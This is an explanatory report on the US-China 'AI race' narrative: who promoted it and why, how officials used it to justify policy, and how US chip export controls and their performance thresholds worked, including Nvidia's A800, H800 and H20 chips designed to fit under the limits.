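# The US-China "AI Race" as a Reason for Government Action: Chip Export Controls, Stargate and the 2025 AI Action Plan

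## What does it mean to say that the United States and China are in an AI race?

The phrase "AI race" describes the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and China as a contest that one country will win and the other will lose. American officials and technology companies have used it to argue for restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China, for enormous data centres at home and for lighter regulation of AI firms. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, the national strategy that the Trump administration published in July 2025, opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. That week President Trump said at an event titled "Winning the AI Race" that America would win it, as Axios reported in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). People who use the phrase do not agree on what winning would mean.

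### Models, chips and AGI

The contest centres on general-purpose AI models, programs that can write text, produce computer code, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains how they are made. Developers feed very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. Those strengths, called "weights", are in effect the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The most capable models at a given moment are called "frontier" models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the leading American ones, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds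 of millions of dollars.

Much of that money buys compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models. *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated report by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. Developers keep paying for more because it has consistently produced better models. Newer "reasoning" models also use more compute each time they answer a question, because they work through intermediate steps first. Research needs compute too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter chip controls, points out that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements.

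The chips that do this work are specialised and come from very few places. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips attract so much attention from governments because the United States and its partners control most of the supply of advanced chips, and because customs officers can count physical goods but can't easily track ideas and model weights sent electronically.

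AI development might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for either. The second term has also become confusing because in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, uses the existing legal definition of AI, which includes spam filters.

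### Four contests under one word

The best-known version of the race is the race to AGI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) reports that national security circles in Washington picture it as a sprint that ends within a few years, when one country gets there first, but the paper disputes this picture. On the strongest view, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. This version of the race comes closest to having a finish line, but models improve unevenly, excelling at some hard tasks while failing at easy ones, so two observers could disagree for years about whether a system had crossed it. Reaching AGI would also not produce dominance by itself. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters what they would do next if they reached AGI a year or two before China.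 Without a plan for turning that lead into lasting dominance, they would have only a head start.

Military strength is a different contest, and its promoters don't expect it to end soon. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", as GovCIO Media reported in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Winning means keeping American forces ahead in intelligence, targeting, cyber operations and autonomous weapons for as long as the rivalry lasts, and having the best model is only part of that. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treat the use of AI inside armed forces and intelligence agencies as a race of its own, and worry that the United States is losing its advantage because procurement is slow.

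In the American strikes on Iran in February 2026, an old AI model built into a working military system was more useful than newer models that the military could not yet use. *The Great AI Game*, Späth's (2026) analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that planners selected more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours using the Pentagon's Maven system, which ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. That version of Claude was reportedly 20 months old because newer ones had not cleared security certification, as the technology executive Alvin Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

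The Trump administration's technology advisers have often meant something more commercial. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that the race was about getting most of the world to use the American AI stack, meaning US chips, cloud services, models and applications offered abroad as a package. "The metric is market share," he said, as quoted in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar" at the time, said in MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* that the US would have won if its technology made up, say, 80 per cent of global compute in five years. A government can at least hit or miss such a target, but customers can leave the year after, and market share is hard to measure. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens (fragments of text) that models process,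 which outsiders can barely do for Chinese systems.

The race can also be about diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy. Winning would mean higher productivity, and one country's gain need not be the other's loss. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman compares frontier models to ever-faster cars, where the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. He thinks growth will depend much more on how people use AI in their jobs than on who has the best model. RAND calls this contest a marathon, which fits its pace, but it has no finish line because an economy never finishes adopting new technology.

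A country can lead in one of these contests and trail in another. In October 2026 Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Kliment, in *What is the “AI race” anyway?*, that the United States was winning on the most capable models while China was winning on getting people around the world to use its models. An official's claim that America is "ahead" or "falling behind" therefore means little unless the official specifies which contest.

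### The missing finish line

Some critics reject the race metaphor altogether. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the Action Plan's comparison with the space race. They write that the space race had an obvious end, planting a flag on the Moon, but AI has no such endpoint, so a lead shows only who is ahead at the time. In their view, a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it into lasting submission. If officials intend any of these, Arbel and Tokson argue, they owe the public a debate about it.

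Unlike in a footrace, the leader's progress in AI may also help the follower advance, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

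Arbel and Tokson admit exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft, and in the lithography machines that print the finest chip circuits, have lasted for decades because they rest on factories and hands-on skill. This matters for policy because the most advanced chips depend on those lithography machines, even though AI models are among the technologies that leak. The objection therefore weakens the idea of a permanent lead in models more than the idea of a long lead in hardware.

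Supporters of competing hard with China have already conceded part of the critics' argument. Anthropic, for example, writes that "race" can give a false impression of a finish line and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage. The critics therefore have a good answer to Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins", but not yet to the more modest claim that a temporary lead can be very valuable if it comes at the right moment.

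Cyber operations offer the best evidence for that claim. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Such leads are short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download, trailed closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months. But six months is long enough to break into a network or to repair one. Furman, who thinks nobody can win the race, agrees that second best may not be good enough in cybersecurity and espionage.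 In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding grants that Chinese rules might force a laboratory to share such a discovery with the state, but he finds the rules ambiguous and doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

The military case is weaker. Anthropic claims that a government can deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Ding's research suggests that adoption is slower, since electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Graylin adds that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that an AI lead could disappear in weeks or months unless its holder was willing to launch an untested, all-out attack. A short lead would matter most if a war happened during it, and nobody can plan that timing.

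The largest claim concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted by 404 Media in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). The faster progress is, the larger the gap that a given delay leaves. If a measure of progress grows fivefold a year, as training compute has, a rival six months behind trails by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace, so that the measure grew 25-fold a year, the same six-month delay would leave the rival behind by a factor of five.

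Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, that hardware and electricity will become the bottleneck, and that China builds power capacity very fast. The follower would also get this boost once its own systems reached that stage. The outcome then depends on how far the leader can get before the follower catches up or physical limits slow it down. History is a poor guide here, as Ding partly concedes, because past technologies such as electric motors did not design their successors.

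Even people who accept the case for a temporary lead have trouble saying how long it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be attainable, but that doesn't show it would be enough.

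### Motive and justification

A motive for a policy is a consideration that led officials to choose it, and without which they would have done something else. A justification is the reason they give to other people. The two are often the same, but an official may sincerely act on a mistaken belief about China, or cite a sound one to sell a decision made for other reasons. Whether an argument is correct therefore doesn't settle whether it influenced the policy. Four tests help to tell whether it did.

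Officials' private statements are the strongest evidence. Internal memos, meeting notes and later testimony under oath show how people talked when they had no audience to win over. Such records are scarce for recent decisions, and memoirs and anonymous briefings are a poor substitute because officials usually want to look far-sighted in them.

Timing is easier to check. If people wanted a policy before anyone connected it with China, the race did not give them the idea. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Facebook was then in trouble over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and that two years earlier Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square in a stunt to court the Chinese government.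 Facebook would very likely have opposed regulation without any rivalry with China. The test can mislead, though, because a new argument can get a proposal adopted after years of inaction.

The same argument has also been used to support opposite policies. At the Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling American chips to China was self-defeating because they would improve Chinese models, while Krishnan said that sales would slow Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by taking revenue from them. If "we must beat China" supports both a ban and a sale, it is not enough to explain why a government chose one of them. Opposite policies don't show that anybody was lying, because people sometimes honestly disagree about which contest is under way. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) explains that a government that expects a war fought with AI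 will withhold its technology, one that wants market share will sell it, and one that wants allies will sell it with conditions.

Finally, revenue, share prices, campaign money, jobs and a general dislike of regulation may also have been motives. Graylin observes that the most vocal believers in a decisive advantage are AI laboratories and their investors, who stand to gain from lighter rules and more public funding. The Trump administration has required Nvidia to give it a share of its revenue from chip sales to China, so the government has a financial interest in those sales. None of this proves that talk of China was a pretext, because most policies have several motives. The most useful evidence comes from decisions that went against the interests of whoever made them, since a company that asks for a rule that hurts its own sales is harder to suspect of using China as a pretext.

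## Who promoted the race narrative, and why did it take hold in Washington?

American talk of an AI race with China grew rapidly in 2017, after the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council described AI as a contest between nations and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". But it also described China as a latecomer, noting that other leading countries already had AI strategies while China lacked original theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and enough top researchers.

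Americans paid more attention to the plan's ambition than to its admission. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) records that some saw the plan as the start of a new period of technological competition. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who studies how the narrative arose, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that press coverage turned the plan into a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. She calls the plan a "dreamy shopping list" with little substance on how to carry it out. Translation may also have made it sound more aggressive. Chinese has no articles, so the 2030 goal could mean "a" primary centre rather than "the" primary centre, though Siegel doesn't insist on either reading. Some readers also took a passage on basic research to be about AGI, though it more probably concerned general-purpose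 methods.

Even on the softer reading of the plan, China's government wanted the country to be among the world's leaders in AI within 13 years, so Americans had reason to see a competitor. The plan did not show that the two countries were in a winner-takes-all race, but some Americans went straight to that conclusion. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic.

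### Eric Schmidt's commission

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, brought the idea into government. He already sat on a Pentagon advisory board when the Chinese plan came out. According to Siegel, he had once thought little of China's prospects, but by the end of 2017 he was urging the public to take them seriously. He then suggested a national commission on AI, and Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote a letter in support. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Schmidt became chairman while holding venture capital interests of his own. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reported that observers considered him unique, both in how many government bodies he worked with and in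 the results he got.

The commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They considered China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. The commissioners also wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade, as quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*.

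Schmidt and Work wanted $40 billion for AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories. They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They also proposed a technology council in the White House and an academy to train digital specialists for government. The full report also recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

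Some of the commissioners' argument made sense without any race. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, produced the vast majority of the most advanced chips. A country that depends on that plant has a reason to build others, whoever is ahead in AI. The commissioners also did not want to cut China off completely. They thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", according to South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. Later advocates repeated the statement about winning but mostly left out this qualification.

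Schmidt summed up the commission's message as a need for "more money, more talent, stronger leadership". He and other commissioners said the work of persuading decision makers was now beginning, VentureBeat reported. In *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the national security think tank CNAS welcomed the report on the day of its release as the "opening salvo" of a wider technology strategy. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, went on to the White House, where he helped lay the groundwork for the chip rules of October 2022.

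### From competition to a "Manhattan Project"

The 2021 commissioners worried about AI in general, including its use in surveillance, disinformation, cyber attacks and cheap armed drones. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, attention in Washington moved to AGI. According to Transformer, three beliefs spread among Biden administration officials and the experts around them: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Two essays published in 2024 turned these beliefs into advice for governments.

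Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of only months might be decisive. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and electricity. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for China accepting safety norms and limits on the technology's spread. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) places the essay under the "dominance doctrine", the belief that advanced AI would give one actor a decisive strategic advantage.

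Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would expand its AI quickly and keep the most important chips from its rivals. It would then offer other countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they moved towards liberal democracy. Those that refused would face the coalition's superior armed forces. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed.

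Both plans depend on the losing side accepting defeat calmly. Aschenbrenner saw this problem and wanted the offer partly to prevent a last-ditch Chinese attempt at sabotage. But a Chinese leader who read either essay in 2024 would have had good reason to speed up AI development long before any offer arrived.

The idea reached an official document in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to MeriTalk. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, told Axios (2025) that he had contracts with AI companies in mind, because the government had also relied on contractors for the Moon landing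 and for the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

Kuiken's argument did not require evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Military planners often reason this way, and sometimes they should. But no intelligence finding could count against this assumption, because the United States would have to race whether or not its spies found a Chinese crash programme. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which leaves open whether anybody could control it.

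Experts disagreed about who was ahead. The commissioners judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The day before they published, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind in AI. The Harvard Crimson (2024) noted that he had changed his position.

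### What the companies asked for

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, examines the companies' part in promoting the race narrative, and one of the researchers based an article in Transformer on their work. The article compares what technology leaders said about China in advertisements, white papers, essays and congressional testimony with the policies they wanted and the money they stood to make. This case-based history can show that companies used the race argument and what they used it for, but not how much it mattered, because it doesn't compare campaigns that invoked China with similar campaigns that didn't.

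Defence suppliers that wanted government customers promoted the race narrative. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which held a $249 million Pentagon deal, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". The ad included a code linking to a letter with a five-point plan. Palantir, a data analysis company that won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, also pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though the increase may have had other causes.

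OpenAI has used the argument for almost as long as the Chinese plan has existed. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to the rivalry. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. Data centres affect how much AI a country can build and run. The copyright request would also settle OpenAI's dispute with American authors and publishers in its favour.

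Other companies used competition with China as an argument against new rules. Mark Zuckerberg had set the pattern in 2018, when he told senators that Chinese firms were a "real strategic and competitive threat". In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that asked Californians to lobby their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That would be true only if safety tests delayed American models by more than their lead over Chinese ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used. His objection was not about China, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument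 worked.

The campaigns have since grown. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has tracked the use of the race argument in disputes over antitrust and privacy law, and believes it has grown from an occasional talking point into an institutional position. Universities have used the argument too. MIT CSAIL (2025), a computer science laboratory, warned in a submission to the government that cuts to research funds would hurt America's "competitive edge".

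### Why Washington listened

The lobbyists' race narrative took hold partly because it arrived when the first Trump administration was starting a trade war and relations with China were already getting worse. Siegel adds that few officials in Washington could judge claims about AI independently, and few knew China at first hand. Former technology executives filled the gap and were influential even on subjects, such as Chinese policymaking, that they would not have learned about in a career at a company like Google.

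The race narrative also appealed to both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples, including President Biden's insistence in his January 2025 farewell address that America and not China must lead in AI, and two statements from a Senate hearing that May. The Republican Ted Cruz said there that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Because politicians who agree on little else can agree on this goal, the narrative is useful to anyone trying to pass a bill. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Siegel has heard of people cynically planning to invoke China in Congress because it "gets the people going".

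In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach studied how ideas about AI pass between companies and legislators. She analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach coded the testimony by theme and found that industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Senators took up all three ideas. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

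Her examples show how flexible the race narrative is. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven" regulation and recommended America's market-driven approach. Opponents of SB 1047 instead presented China as a rival that would pull ahead if Americans had to follow more rules. Both arguments favored lighter rules for American companies. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, raised a different concern, saying that China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values and asking how to promote AI that would strengthen democracy.

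Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up, so her study can't show how common AI nationalism was. It also can't show that Coons got his view from the witnesses, since he may well have already held it. Her "industry" category is also broad, as it includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

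Older fears of Asia may explain some of the AI race narrative's appeal. Siegel points to Kerry McInerney's research on "yellow techno-peril", which examines how Americans picture China as a single, monolithic threat. The term adapts "Yellow Peril", the racist idea of an Asian menace to the West. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, connects today's language with that history, which included the lynching of immigrants. Asian Americans have a stake in this because suspicion of a foreign government easily spreads to people who share its citizens' ancestry. Scientists are especially exposed, because officials, Siegel says, now tend to see any joint research with Chinese colleagues as a risk, although such collaboration helped build the field. It is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from talk about AI and how much from the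 wider hostility between the two countries, and policy circles have not tried very hard to find out. At a conference on China recorded by the Sinica Podcast, race and xenophobia came up only in audience questions, and one questioner remarked that nobody had mentioned the subject all day.

### Self-interest and truth

Companies profited from the race narrative, since a firm that sells chips or software to the Pentagon gains when it warns about Chinese AI. Their self-interest doesn't make the narrative false, but it is a reason to give their word less weight and to look for evidence from other sources.

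Evidence that China is a capable competitor with strong state support is easy to find, and little of it comes from people with an interest in promoting a race. The State Council published its own ambitions, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national network for pooling compute, and Chinese models that were closing the gap with the best American ones. The claim that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence in order to dominate the world would lose most of its support without testimony from interested parties. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), argues that this version is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". RAND's researchers, who take Chinese competition seriously, also found that discussion in Beijing centred on economic and industrial uses.

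David Edelman, speaking on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said that the race looked to him like an after-the-fact rationalisation in the United States, but that China had a real political and economic imperative built around a race. If he is right, Americans have been using a partly true argument opportunistically.

Some promoters clearly believed the race narrative, though. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Such briefings are weaker evidence than internal records, but these officials had no shares that stood to gain from the narrative. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essay and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Critics treat the fund as a sign of his motives, but someone who believed his forecast would also invest in it.

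Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophe rather than profit, paid for much of the research behind the Biden administration's approach, though it had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close ties to Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article attacking the narrative. Because the foundation has funded both sides of the argument, its interests are not a reason to reject one side and accept the other.

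The companies also disagreed with one another. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, while Nvidia called controls "misguided" and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed strengthening them. This split is hard to reconcile with a single industry plot. But each company's view of the race suited its own business, and none campaigned for a rule that would clearly have cost it money. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need them.

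## How did the race justify restricting chip exports to China?

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred American companies from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence, and said it would refuse most applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule and added to it repeatedly before Biden left office in January 2025. Officials defended the controls mainly as a way to hold back China's armed forces. People who believed in a race to AGI liked them because they might slow Chinese AI of every kind.

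### Why the government chose chips

Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, and a government can keep chips from a rival more easily than ideas or model weights. A developer who can't buy the best chips has to link many more weak ones, which uses more electricity and leaves chips idle while data moves between them. New suppliers can't easily replace the existing ones, because even TSMC depends on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The United States and its allies can therefore deny China both the chips and the machines it would need to make its own.

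American law applies to factories in Taiwan through "foreign direct product" rules, under which the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. Many of the restricted chips are made this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

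Chip export controls only work while China can't make the chips itself. BIS told companies in 2023 that it had targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese firms need and China doesn't manufacture, but it conceded that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill the gap. Cutting off China's supply of foreign chips makes a domestic chip industry more valuable to Beijing. That gives Washington a reason to restrict chipmaking tools too, and then their parts and software, and the rules expanded in this way for two years.

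The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the export controls, traces the idea for them to researchers who worried about dangerous AI in anyone's hands. They proposed "compute governance", or controlling AI by controlling the hardware, and a 2018 report called *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* helped spread the idea. In 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, brought the idea to the White House and the Commerce Department, where there was already interest in "choke point" technologies. So at least some of the people behind the controls were thinking about very advanced AI well before most of Washington.

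### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the change of policy on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of his national commission. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that American export controls had followed a "sliding scale" that required the country to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

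Under a sliding scale, Chinese buyers still get better chips as the best chips improve, only a few years late. In October 2022, BIS instead set a fixed limit, slightly below the score of Nvidia's A100 chip. The next generation, the H100, scores 3.3 times that limit, and each later generation widens the gap between the limit and the best chips without any new rule.

Sullivan's sentence was about chips, though. He listed AI as one of several computing technologies, along with microelectronics and quantum information, and gave biotechnology and clean energy the same importance. He didn't mention AGI. He said Russia had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment after the United States and its allies cut off its supplies, and concluded that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and even "over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". The speech therefore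 supports both a race for technological leadership and a narrower plan to weaken a foreign army.

### The 2022 and 2023 rules, and how Nvidia designed around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips above a set speed, goods for Chinese supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also tightened limits on 28 Chinese organisations already on the BIS Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that need special licences. The rule required Americans to get a licence to help make advanced chips in China, even if they could not know what the chips were for. BIS put the rule into force almost at once, and later explained that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up.

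To separate powerful AI chips from ordinary ones, BIS needed a number. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation, which is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) renamed the result total processing performance (TPP) and gave a clearer formula:

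TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. It also includes the bit length, so using shorter, less precise numbers doesn't alone raise a chip's score.

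Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the limit of 4,800. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same (624 × 8 = 4,992).

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high, so the H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

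The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included this condition because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia reduced the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its AI processing speed unchanged and legally sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which kept the full score of 15,832. In 2023 BIS wrote that it had learned of further chips that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the data-transfer condition.

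It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each under the limit, into a machine as powerful as a restricted one. Since then, a data-centre chip has needed a licence or advance notice to BIS if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For the weaker chips in this range, exporters could notify BIS and go ahead if the government did not object within 25 days.

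Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is less than half of 4,800 and 32 points below 2,400, the limit that mattered. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which makes its density 2.9, just low enough to avoid the other limit.

| Chip | TPP | Data transfer (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
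|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. The H20 has more memory than the original H100, and memory matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. As reasoning models made running models more important, supporters of the controls came to see the H20 as the last gap in the hardware restrictions, according to The Cairo Review. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, then reversed the decision.

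In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China. Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

### Tools, memory and the rest of the world

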